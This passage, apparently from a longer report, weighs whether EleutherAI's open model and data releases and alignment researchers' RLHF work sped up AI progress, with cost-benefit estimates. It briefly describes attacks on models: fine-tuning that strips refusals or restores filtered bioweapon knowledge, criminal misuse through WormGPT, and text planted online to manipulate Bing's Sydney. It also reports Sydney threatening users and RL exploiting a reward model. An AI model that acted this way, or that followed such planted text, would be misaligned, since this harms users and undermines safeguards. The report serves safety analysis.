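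EleutherAI also published the Evaluation Harness, software that runs the same tests on any language model. Safety researchers can use it, as can companies checking whether a new model beats their old one. Pythia, a family of models aimed more at researchers, includes copies saved throughout training and a record of the order in which each model saw its data, so that people can study how a model learns.

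### The 2021 case for release

In 2021 EleutherAI published a short defense of its plan to release a GPT-3-like model. It described AI safety as one of the most important problems to work on, if not the most important, and said its members were "quite certain" that releasing the model would be good for society. Some of the argument's premises have held up much better than others.

EleutherAI thought the first AI to change the world might be a scaled-up transformer, the design behind GPT-3, without any radically new idea. Many safety researchers were then working on abstract theories of rational agents. EleutherAI was closer to the truth, since the strongest models of 2026 descend from the same design, though their developers have added a great deal of reinforcement learning.

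EleutherAI concluded that safety researchers needed direct access to large models, because some abilities appear only at scale and nobody can examine a model's inner workings through a company's text interface. The point about inner workings is plainly right. The need for new models was more debatable, because OpenAI had published all of GPT-2 by the end of 2019. Leahy recalls skeptics asking him to name three experiments that required a bigger model. He thought the question missed the point, which was to study the models closely and see what turned up.

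EleutherAI also reasoned that models of GPT-3's size could not be dangerous enough to end the world, because GPT-3 existed and the world had not ended. This turned out to be correct, but GPT-3's record was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI could have switched GPT-3 off if something had gone wrong, which nobody can do with a published file. EleutherAI said in the post that it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3, but it gave no rule for sizes in between.

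EleutherAI's boldest claim was that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 happened the moment OpenAI published the paper. The paper showed that just making a language model bigger worked, and after that any well-funded group could do the same. OpenAI expected a lead of about six months at best. This was roughly right for rich companies. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a better model, by December 2020, and at least nine closed models were in GPT-3's class within two years of the paper.

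But EleutherAI also argued that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, almost anyone could. The volunteers never built one. Nobody published a model of that class until Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, two years after the paper, and Meta gave the full version only to researchers who applied for it. The post did not explain where the 99% figure came from.

The argument also depends on EleutherAI's assumption that the most dangerous 1% of bad actors would do more than 99% of the harm, and that these people could afford to train their own models. Without that assumption, the argument is flawed, because if poor researchers need EleutherAI's help to get a model, so do poor criminals. Hobbhahn and Räuker made a similar point in an exchange with a member of EleutherAI, writing that if a researcher who cares about safety can benefit from access, so can one who doesn't.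 Marius Hobbhahn later co-founded Apollo Research.

The post dismissed withholding language models as security theater and compared the models to Photoshop, which society had learned to live with. ChatGPT made fluent machine-written text widely available in November 2022, so keeping GPT-J private would have delayed the spread of such text by at most 17 months. EleutherAI did see some use for secrecy, since its members kept some of their findings private for fear of speeding up AI.

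Momentum may have influenced the decision to publish as much as argument did. Trazzi offers as an excuse that nobody expected the Discord server to attract thousands of people, and that once the work was going well, the organizers could hardly have told volunteers who had worked for months not to publish the result. One reader replied that this was a good description of how people end up creating catastrophic risks in general.

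### What companies took from the releases

When GPT-NeoX-20B came out, Black and colleagues argued that it would do little to advance capabilities, because the organizations working hardest to advance them already had stronger models and many groups had shown that they could build one. They added that the argument depended on the circumstances of this release.

This defense covers the model but not the data. According to a footnote in the same paper, the developers of Jurassic-1 privately confirmed training it on the Pile. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company and commercial rival to OpenAI, launched Jurassic-1 in August 2021, within eight months of the Pile's release. The model had 178 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. In their own papers, Microsoft and Nvidia reported using parts of the Pile for a 530-billion-parameter model, and Meta reported using parts of it for OPT.

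These links are well established, because the companies disclosed them and had no reason to make them up. The Pile's value to the companies is much harder to estimate. The dataset consists of text that already existed, and a company that can pay for a training run on that scale can also pay engineers to collect text. The most likely benefit is that it saved a small team at each company some months of work.

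Frontier labs also picked up engineering ideas. GPT-J does the two kinds of computation in each transformer layer at the same time instead of one after the other. According to Black and colleagues, this raised training speed by 15%. Google adopted the design for PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter model of April 2022, credited GPT-J's creators, and reported about the same gain. The GPT-NeoX paper, published that month, claimed that the most aggressive organizations were unlikely to benefit.

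The gain was real but small. If the computing power behind leading models grows about fourfold a year, a 15% saving equals roughly five weeks of that growth. The gain is worth less if Google's engineers would have found the trick themselves, which seems fairly likely.

EleutherAI has described its influence differently to politicians. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a US Senate forum, Stella Biderman called open-source researchers the "core innovation engine" of AI. She regretted that Google had never released Minerva, its model for mathematics, and said that EleutherAI had just published its own models to fill the gap. Open research can drive the field forward even if EleutherAI's own models are too far behind to matter, but an organization that makes the first claim to win public funding has a harder time making the second to worried safety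 researchers.

### The pirated books

Books3, a collection of almost 200,000 books from Bibliotik, many still under copyright, has caused the most lasting trouble. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), including several EleutherAI members, acknowledge that using unlicensed text led to takedown notices against the Pile under US copyright law.

Meta listed Books3 among the training data for its first LLaMA models, and authors sued the company in 2023. In a separate case, a federal judge found that one of Anthropic's founders had downloaded Books3 in early 2021. So major companies almost certainly obtained these books because somebody had packaged them for AI training.

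The damage to authors is harder to establish. In June 2025 a judge ruled for Meta, largely because the authors suing it had not shown that its models hurt the market for their books. Anthropic agreed that year to pay authors $1.5 billion, but over other, larger pirate libraries that it had downloaded later. Meta used those libraries too, which suggests that both companies would have found pirated books without EleutherAI's help. EleutherAI still made such books easier to find, before any court had considered whether training on them was legal.

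### GPT-4chan and WormGPT

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned GPT-J on three and a half years of posts from /pol, an especially toxic board on the website 4chan. He then used bots running the model to post on the same board. They wrote more than 30,000 posts in 48 hours, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Kilcher called it a prank. He also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, where people downloaded it over a thousand times before the site blocked it. Hugging Face looked for a way to give only researchers access but could not find one.

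The link to EleutherAI is as firm as possible, because Kilcher explained publicly what he had done. The case that EleutherAI's release made a difference is weaker, because Meta had released open models of similar size about six months earlier, and one of those would have worked just as well. The harm also seems small, since the bots were imitating people who were already on the board. The episode matters more because it showed that one person could turn an open model into something its makers would never have published.

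WormGPT is a more serious case, but the evidence is weaker. In July 2023 the security firm SlashNext described it as a chatbot that a seller was advertising on a hacking forum for writing fraudulent emails and malicious software. The seller said it ran on GPT-J. The claim is plausible because GPT-J was free and hadn't been trained to refuse requests, but it comes from an anonymous person selling a criminal product. Even if it's true, the seller had other options by then, since Meta's LLaMA models had leaked that spring. Tools that criminals later sold under the WormGPT name ran on models from other companies.

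Both cases show that release gave people without the money to train a large model something they could not have made themselves. EleutherAI treated such people as unimportant in its 2021 argument, but it allowed for small harms of this kind, so the cases don't refute the argument.

### Safety research on open models

Researchers soon used these models for experiments they could not have run on GPT-3, because the work required access to a model's internals. Kevin Meng, David Bau and their colleagues used GPT-2 and GPT-J to find where a language model stores a fact. They scrambled the model's input, then restored its internal signals a few at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. They could then edit the weights at that point in the model so that it would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

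Other studies also needed the training data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the opening words of passages from the Pile and checked how often the models reproduced the rest word for word. Larger models had memorized more. Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues found that GPT-J was much better at arithmetic problems whose numbers appeared often in the Pile, which suggests that some of its apparent arithmetic ability was closer to recall. No outsider could have done either study on GPT-3, because OpenAI had not published the model's training data.

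Black and colleagues cite a list of papers on the limits and ethics of language models as proof that the benefits of release "are not hypothetical". The list is better evidence for openness in general than for EleutherAI's releases, because it includes work from 2020, before EleutherAI had released any model. Meng and Bau's method also worked on GPT-2, so EleutherAI's GPT-J mainly let them check it on a larger model.

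EleutherAI now counts more than 100 million downloads of its models and over 200 papers from its research. These totals give some indication of reach, but they are weak evidence about safety. The download count doesn't distinguish between downloads by students, spammers and alignment researchers, and many of the papers are about other subjects, such as mathematics or protein structure.

EleutherAI also influenced people's careers and views. Leahy says that four of the five core members who changed jobs because of EleutherAI went into alignment. He and Black founded Conjecture, an alignment company in London, in 2022. He also says he knows several professors who came to the server out of interest in large models and left taking alignment seriously. This influence may be EleutherAI's most important benefit if his account is accurate, but the evidence is largely a founder's own statements.

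### Cleaner data and models that know less

EleutherAI's more recent work deals partly with problems that its early releases illustrated. Kandpal and colleagues set out to show that a decent model can be trained without pirated books. Their Common Pile, from June 2025, holds 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources that they judged to be in the public domain or under a license allowing any use. Much of the effort went into checking licenses, because people often repost copyrighted work under a license they have no right to grant. The team left out whole collections whose license labels it did not trust and manually reviewed the thousand websites that supplied the most text.

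The team then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, which did about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. The Llama models date from 2023, so licensed text was enough to train a small model comparable to those of about two years earlier. The Common Pile gives developers a lawful alternative, though they don't have to use it. It also provides several terabytes of free training data, so a critic who counts the Pile as a capability spillover should count the Common Pile too.

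*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, is easier to classify as safety work. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusal away, usually within a few hundred steps. The researchers tried to keep the dangerous knowledge out from the start. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They used all the data for one model, and versions without documents related to biological weapons for others.

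Their filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for terms from a list that another language model had compiled from 24,453 papers on risky biology. This stage cleared 91.6% of the main training documents. A small classifier then identified which of the rest were actually about the dangerous subjects. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the main training data.

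The team measured the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice test of biology relevant to weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, whereas random guessing should score 25%. The researchers therefore removed items that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

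The researchers then simulated an attack by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing material over 10,000 steps, which took 17 hours on two chips. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards.

Filtering has a major weakness, because an attacker with the right papers or a search tool could get around it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it answered well. A second technique, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, blocked this attack. But no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. The test also measured knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon, and the models were far weaker than the best open ones.

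Several frontier developers said around the same time that they were also filtering their training data, but none had published exactly what they removed or how well it worked. EleutherAI's open experiment, with matched models that anyone can examine, would have been hard to replace. EleutherAI's thinking had also moved far, from arguing in 2021 that withholding a model provided no security to withholding knowledge from the model four years later.

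### Would someone else have released open models?

Meta published open models of up to 13 billion parameters in December 2021, nine months after GPT-Neo and six months after GPT-J. It released OPT three months after GPT-NeoX-20B, with the smaller versions free for researchers to download. An international collaboration released BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, in July 2022. Judging by these dates, EleutherAI made each size of model available three to nine months before somebody else would have.

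That estimate is probably too low, because the substitutes were not independent of EleutherAI. Meta trained OPT partly on the Pile, and EleutherAI says that members of its community contributed to BLOOM. EleutherAI's example may also have made publication seem normal to companies that would otherwise have hesitated. The benefits should be discounted for substitutes too, since a researcher who used GPT-J in 2021 could have used a Meta model the following year. This discount is smallest for Pythia, because companies had little reason to publish hundreds of partly trained models.

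On October 1, 2022, Sam Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI was the company behind Stable Diffusion, an open image generator released that August. Altman thought releasing the model would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit, and Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces it.

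Not everyone there wanted to hurry. techyes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026) quotes a message objecting to getting a release out within weeks, no matter what, because of a rumor that Stability was about to open-source a similar model. OpenAI did not carry out Altman's plan, and it didn't release its next open language model until 2025. In the meantime, Meta's LLaMA models became available through a leak in March 2023, and one of them matched GPT-3 on most tests and could run on a good home computer.

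Altman's email is good evidence that by late 2022 an open model of GPT-3's class was coming whatever EleutherAI did. It is weaker evidence about 2020 and 2021, when EleutherAI made its main decisions. Stability, the company Altman was worried about, is also a poor example of an independent replacement because it belonged partly to the same network as EleutherAI. Phang and colleagues thank Stability for supporting EleutherAI, and EleutherAI lists Stable Diffusion among the projects its members helped with.

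His reasoning about money points to an effect that neither side usually counts. An open release could slow investment a little if a free model leaves new companies with less to sell. It could also increase investment by giving a startup a product without the cost of training a model.

### An estimate in units of the GPT-3 paper

Trazzi made the only serious attempt to add all this up, in a forum comment after his interview with Leahy. He estimated eight effects in units of the harm done by publishing the GPT-3 paper, so −1 means as much harm as the paper did and +1 means enough good to cancel it. For each effect, he gave a range he thought was 80% likely to contain the true value.

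| Effect of EleutherAI | 80% range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the Pile | −0.4 to −0.1 | −0.25 |
| Interesting researchers in bigger models | −0.1 to −0.025 | −0.0625 |
| Future open models that use its infrastructure | −1 to −0.1 | −0.55 |
| Publishing GPT-J | −0.4 to 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Interesting machine-learning researchers in alignment | 0.2 to 1 | 0.6 |
| Core members moving into alignment | 0.25 to 1 | 0.625 |
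| Interesting alignment researchers in current AI methods | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Creating a space where both groups talk | 0.35 to 0.8 | 0.575 |

Trazzi added up the lower ends and the upper ends separately and got a range of −1 to 3.275, which he called plausibly net good. He warned that probabilities don't really work this way. He gave each effect about a one-in-ten chance of falling below the lower end of its range. If the eight effects are independent, the chance that all of them fall below their lower ends is about one in a hundred million, so the summed range is much too wide.

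A better method treats each range as the middle 80% of a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The midpoints then add up as usual. The half-widths, meaning the distance from each midpoint to the end of its range, have to be squared, added and turned back with a square root:

total midpoint = 2.1 − 0.9625 ≈ 1.14

total half-width = √(0.15² + 0.0375² + 0.45² + 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.375² + 0.2² + 0.225²) ≈ 0.84

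This gives an 80% range of about 0.3 to 2.0 and a roughly 96% chance that EleutherAI did more good than harm. Trazzi's inputs thus imply more confidence than he expressed. Adding the ends of the ranges would be correct only if all eight errors were perfectly correlated, in which case the chance of a positive total would be about 75%. The actual chance should be between these two figures, because a person who overrates alignment research will probably overrate all four of the positive effects.

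The estimate's positive sign depends on Trazzi's guesses. If the four positive effects are less than 46% as large as he guessed, the midpoint turns negative. The positive effects also seem to overlap. A space where machine-learning and alignment researchers talk is valuable mostly because it interests the one group in the other's work, which he counts separately. Without the entry for the space, the 80% range becomes about −0.25 to 1.4, which again includes harm.

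Trazzi's unit makes his guesses hard to check. If the GPT-3 paper brought rival models forward by six months, his midpoint for the core members' career changes implies that four people moving into alignment was worth nearly four months of extra time before advanced AI. That may be right, but he doesn't explain how he converted careers into months. His figures for harm are no better supported. EleutherAI's claim that over 99% of GPT-3's damage came with the paper would leave less than 0.01 of a unit for everything that followed, but Trazzi assigns at least 0.1 to the Pile alone. He also leaves out criminal misuse and the harm to writers whose books were pirated.

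Neither calculation reflects Leahy's uncertainty. He said in 2022 that releasing GPT-J may have been a mistake, though he didn't think it was, and that people who disagreed with him were not being unreasonable.

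## Human-feedback training and the success of ChatGPT

The models that EleutherAI copied were good at continuing text but unreliable at doing what users asked. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, largely fixed this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most of these researchers then worked at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, so this case concerns safety teams inside frontier labs more than independent nonprofits.

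### Why alignment researchers wanted it

Paul Christiano had been writing about the idea since 2015. As he explains in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he thought the simplest plausible way to align a powerful AI was to have people judge its actions and train it to act in ways they rate highly. He expected simple versions to have problems, because people can't easily judge the consequences of a complicated plan, and a system might behave well until it could do damage too fast for anyone to stop. He was more interested in ways to fix these problems, such as iterated amplification, in which AI assistants help a person evaluate work that is too hard for the person to judge alone. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they weren't interested in problems that would arise only if it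 worked.

Christiano joined OpenAI full time in 2017, when it was still a nonprofit. He considered using a program to imitate the human judge, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that real people would make a more compelling demonstration. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, including Shane Legg of DeepMind, described the resulting work in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). They trained software agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips of behavior looked better. Giving 5,000 answers took about five hours, or $36 of labor at the US minimum wage.

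The idea of learning from human ratings predates the 2017 paper, which cites academic work going back years, including a system called TAMER and a formal framework from 2012. The OpenAI and DeepMind group added evidence that the idea worked with modern neural networks and a practical amount of human effort.

Other safety researchers had similar plans. Geoffrey Irving proposed debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, proposed using AI assistants to help people evaluate other AIs, building on the research program in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). All of these plans needed a working version of RLHF first. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AIs at tasks that people struggle to check, defended developing RLHF first in a comment on Ngo's *What just happened?*. He argued that if researchers had skipped this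 simpler method and debate had seemed to work, they couldn't have known whether the debating had helped or whether the human ratings alone were responsible.

### How the method works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied RLHF to GPT-3 in three steps and called the result InstructGPT.

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This is supervised fine-tuning.
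2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers written by the models. The team used the rankings to train a separate network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. The language model then wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to earn higher scores.

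The second step turns rankings into pairs, so a ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons. For each pair, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

Here the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If one answer scores one point higher than another, the reward model predicts that a person would prefer it about 73% of the time.

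In the third step, the language model tries to maximize:

score of answer − β × log(probability under new model / probability under supervised model)

The second term, scaled by β, penalizes the language model for drifting from the model produced in the first step. Without it, training would tend to produce odd answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. The team also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, because RLHF had made the model worse at some standard tests.

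The first step can only teach a model to copy the answers its contractors write. The later steps use the fact that people can often recognize a better answer than they would write. They also take little computing power; reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% as much as training GPT-3.

When asked in French for a story about a time-traveling frog, GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story. InstructGPT also invented facts about half as often (21% against 41%) in tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should use only the supplied text. Its other safety gains were smaller. It was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, about as toxic when given no such instruction, and more toxic when told to be toxic. The team had asked contractors to put helpfulness first during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness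 first only in the final evaluations. This produced a more obedient model, which the alignment team wanted and customers would pay for. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that RLHF had done more to make GPT-3 helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size would.

### From the first paper to ChatGPT

Christiano hoped to have RLHF working on language models by mid-2018. An early prototype, built with OpenAI's Alec Radford on an older kind of network, was not promising enough to scale up. Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017, started a larger team the following year, and finished the first language project in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Part of the team then moved on to applying it. Ryan Lowe eventually led that work, which produced InstructGPT. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

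A paper from this period on summarizing text pleased even Eliezer Yudkowsky, because the researchers had predicted that their method would break down under heavy optimization and had measured how much it did. When a commenter pointed this out in 2026, Richard Ngo said it moved him somewhat toward seeing RLHF as a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

ChatGPT's more direct predecessor was WebGPT, which Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) made by training GPT-3 to search the web with Bing, quote what it found and write an answer. They used about 6,000 human demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons between answers. People preferred the best model's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

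Ngo worked at OpenAI from 2021. In *What just happened?*, he recalls that his colleague John Schulman, a reinforcement-learning specialist, presented WebGPT as alignment research, and that several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it kept WebGPT's question-and-answer format and feedback training and dropped only the unreliable browsing. Another researcher from OpenAI's reinforcement-learning group replied to Ngo that the safety argument for WebGPT had obviously been weak, and recalled saying so to everyone involved at the time.

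Safety researchers also helped make the models bigger. According to *The Infinity Machine*, as Ngo quotes it, Irving's team struggled to get language models to follow instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Radford and Ilya Sutskever had built the first GPT, but Amodei pushed for larger successors and led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 chips. He argued, among other things, that researchers needed a model capable of a meaningful conversation about human values. Ngo understands that Irving supported this strategy and Christiano opposed it.

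Safety researchers' role in training language models may matter more than their work on RLHF. Christiano himself thinks that role is the main argument that they did harm. RLHF cost very little once GPT-3 existed, and it would have had almost no commercial value without a model like it.

### The same work at DeepMind and Anthropic

Around 2018, the few people at DeepMind who thought seriously about AGI mostly expected it to come from agents in simulated worlds. Legg had founded a safety team and a secretive second group that some staff nicknamed the "danger team". Ngo, who worked at DeepMind then, says the danger team spent some time on a huge virtual world where agents would hunt and eat one another. He doesn't think anything came of it. DeepMind paid relatively little attention to OpenAI's first two GPT models.

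In Ngo's account, Irving came to DeepMind from OpenAI arguing that language already contained much of what people had learned from the physical world, which Demis Hassabis doubted. In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, which Ngo considers important for Google's later Gemini models. Hassabis had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy, but he later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

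Amodei left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. In its first paper, Anthropic argued that researchers should study alignment directly now that capable models existed, and described a general language assistant as a laboratory for this work. Ngo objects that Anthropic was building an assistant so that it would have something to align, rather than making an existing one safer. Anthropic next trained an assistant with RLHF, and then replaced many of the human ratings with AI ratings. Ngo does credit the company for not releasing its chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT.

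This history complicates the defense that somebody else would have built ChatGPT anyway. In 2022 the most likely alternatives were DeepMind and Anthropic, where the work also depended on alignment researchers, several of whom had come from OpenAI. If all of these researchers had declined to do it, the next candidate would probably have been Google's LaMDA, a chatbot that did not use RLHF and that Google had kept from the public. Chatbots were coming regardless, but one as polished as ChatGPT might not have arrived in 2022.

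### Would supervised training have done as well?

In January 2023 Christiano argued on the forum LessWrong that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. In his view, people were impressed because the chat format was new to them, anyone could try it, and few had noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. This was an overstatement, since OpenAI had also improved the underlying model in the two and a half years between them.

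Ngo takes Habryka's side and cites InstructGPT's most famous result, that contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ngo mistakenly says that the larger model had received supervised fine-tuning, which would have made this a direct test of Christiano's claim. The larger model was GPT-3 with no fine-tuning, so the result shows the combined benefit of all three steps.

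The paper does contain the right test, and it still favors Ngo. When Ouyang and colleagues compared two models of 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred the one with RLHF to the one with supervised training alone 73% of the time. They preferred it to plain GPT-3 85% of the time. If preferences add up the way the reward model assumes, the feedback stage provided a little under 60% of the total gain:

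log(0.734/0.266) ÷ log(0.85/0.15) ≈ 0.59

This figure is rough because the study's results don't fit that assumption well. InstructGPT also beat a carefully prompted GPT-3 71% of the time. Under the assumption, a good prompt would be about as useful as supervised training, but the paper ranks supervised training higher. The advantage was smaller in *WebGPT*, where people preferred the model with reinforcement learning to the purely supervised one 58% of the time. A simpler method, which generated 64 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest, won 68% of the time.

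Beth Barnes, who founded METR, objected that InstructGPT's result was probably overfitted, since the contractors who judged the model had also supplied the preferences it was trained on. Ngo first said this changed little, but later conceded that it might shrink the hundredfold figure a lot. Results in the paper answer part of the objection. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. Reward models trained on some contractors' preferences predicted other contractors' choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on. So the model had not just learned the quirks of particular people, but it may still have learned to please paid raters in general, who judged answers to questions they had not asked.

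Two later OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 (trained with supervised learning) and text-davinci-003 (trained with RLHF), offered a comparison closer to ChatGPT. Christiano had seen head-to-head tests suggesting real but modest differences between them. One commenter had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT much better on the day it came out. But OpenAI may have changed other things between the two text-davinci models, and text-davinci-002 had also learned partly from outputs that people had rated highly, so its training used human feedback too. Christiano's case is stronger if "without RLHF" means leaving out only the reinforcement learning than if it means doing without human ratings altogether.

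In February 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine Bing that threatened some users and declared its love to a reporter. People called it Sydney, after its internal code name. Habryka took Sydney as a test of the next best method after RLHF, and called the result economically unviable. Ngo also cites Sydney and states as a fact that it had no RLHF, but in the 2023 discussion that was a guess by Gwern, an independent writer on AI. Others thought Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and LaMDA did not. Sydney could also read web pages, and some users planted text online to manipulate it. Microsoft kept the product but shortened the conversations.

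Another commenter suggested that RLHF might do little to improve a chatbot's good answers but much more to prevent terrible ones, which would fit most of this evidence. If so, average ratings understate RLHF's commercial value, because large companies decide whether to launch a chatbot partly by how badly it could embarrass them. A ChatGPT fine-tuned only with supervised learning would probably still have amazed people in its first week, but OpenAI would have found it harder to keep it open to a hundred million users.

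### An estimate in weeks

The argument between Christiano and Habryka in the comments was one of the few attempts to quantify a spillover. Habryka thought ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, through OpenAI's higher valuation and a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano found this implausible because many things had affected AI investment, including the original GPT-3, decisions at Google and the invention of the transformer, and he thought that crediting each of them on this scale would add up to far more than the total.

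Habryka then explained his reasoning. He guessed that total AI investment was $200–500 billion a year and varied by about half depending on the year. He attributed half of that variation, or $50–125 billion, to how well products did. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20% of that amount, which seemed reasonable to him for the biggest AI product in years.

Christiano had not realized that Habryka was defining investment so broadly. He was happy to accept $10 billion as an increase of only 2–5% on that larger total. He also corrected his own objection, because independent causes combine by adding their variances rather than their effects. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100².

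They still disagreed about how much time the money was worth.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment from ChatGPT | 2–5% of the total | About $10 billion |
| Effect of each extra dollar | No adjustment | 3–5 times that of an average AI dollar |
| Acceleration from the investment | 1–2 weeks, or under 1 if the increase lasts one year | 8–16 weeks, including effects on the race |
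| Acceleration from releasing ChatGPT at all | 1–4 weeks | No separate figure |

Habryka gave more weight to this money because he expected much of it to go directly toward AGI, while most AI spending goes to ordinary applications. Multiplying Christiano's 1–2 weeks by 3–5 gives only 3–10 weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate came from a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and from his expectation that extra investment now would attract more later. He worried even more about how many companies would join the race. A few days later, after analysts called ChatGPT the fastest-growing consumer product in history, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

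The total of $200–500 billion is the weakest number here. One commenter calculated that if four big technology companies each invested $50 billion in 2023, each would need to have about 55,000 people working on AI, and guessed that the major companies would spend closer to $50 billion combined. A lower total makes ChatGPT's share larger. Christiano's figures imply a little under half a week of acceleration for each 1% of extra investment, so if $10 billion was 20% of the total, his method would give 8–10 weeks.

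In a footnote that he added much later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, bringing powerful AI forward by a few days. He called this a big acceleration in some sense, and put himself among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, though not in the top ten.

### The estimates in 2026

Investment has since grown far beyond what either of them was discussing. *What just happened?* cites figures showing that AI investment accounted for 39% of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. It also cites a report that five technology companies now spend more on capital projects than the world invests in producing oil and natural gas. That global investment is roughly half a trillion dollars a year, so Habryka's $10 billion is about what the five companies spend in a week.

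Christiano's lowest figure, less than a week, is the hardest to defend because it was for the case in which the extra money lasted only a year, and investment kept rising. Habryka's prediction that investment would attract more investment looks more accurate. So does his fear that more competitors would appear, since Elon Musk founded xAI within months of ChatGPT's launch.

However, the later boom doesn't show that ChatGPT caused it, because companies kept spending as models improved and customers kept paying. Christiano expected the gap between what the public believed about language models and what they could do to close by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If he was right, ChatGPT moved the boom forward by about 15 weeks and advanced AI by less, because chip factories and existing research programs could not all speed up at once.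 At today's rate of spending, a 15-week shift would be worth well over $100 billion, so Habryka's dollar figure could be more than ten times too low even if his estimate of 8–16 weeks is too high. Christiano had suggested measuring how far forward in time investment moved, which has turned out to be a better measure than dollars.

The 15-week estimate would be too short if GPT-4 had needed a free chatbot to get the public's attention. Anthropic and Google were both holding back their chatbots, so without ChatGPT the boom might have started much later in 2023. A range from a few weeks to about four months seems reasonable for the release as a whole. RLHF accounts for only part of that, and Christiano and his colleagues for a smaller part, since Schulman's team might have found something similar without them. Neither estimate included a later effect, though. From 2024, labs made large gains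 by applying reinforcement learning to problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics, and experience with RLHF may have helped them get there sooner.

The research benefit also depends on what would have happened without the work. Christiano says the most compelling argument that his work had little impact is that most of the follow-up research didn't work well on GPT-3. He had expected methods like debate to show interesting results on models about 100 times smaller than they turned out to need. Waiting for somebody else to develop RLHF would therefore have set research back less than he thought at the time. Ngo is harsher, saying that, to a first approximation, the next step in supervising AI "never came". Christiano also suggested discounting the harm because slower progress now may create an overhang that leads to faster and more abrupt progress later.

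The evidence on whether anyone should have foreseen the harm comes from people's recollections. Habryka says he spent about two years before ChatGPT warning people that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. He recalls Christiano replying that if this were true, more capabilities researchers would already be working on RLHF, though he says he may be misremembering. Christiano says he always expected others to develop RLHF eventually and wanted it developed early so that work on the harder problems could begin.

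### What this implies for independent nonprofits

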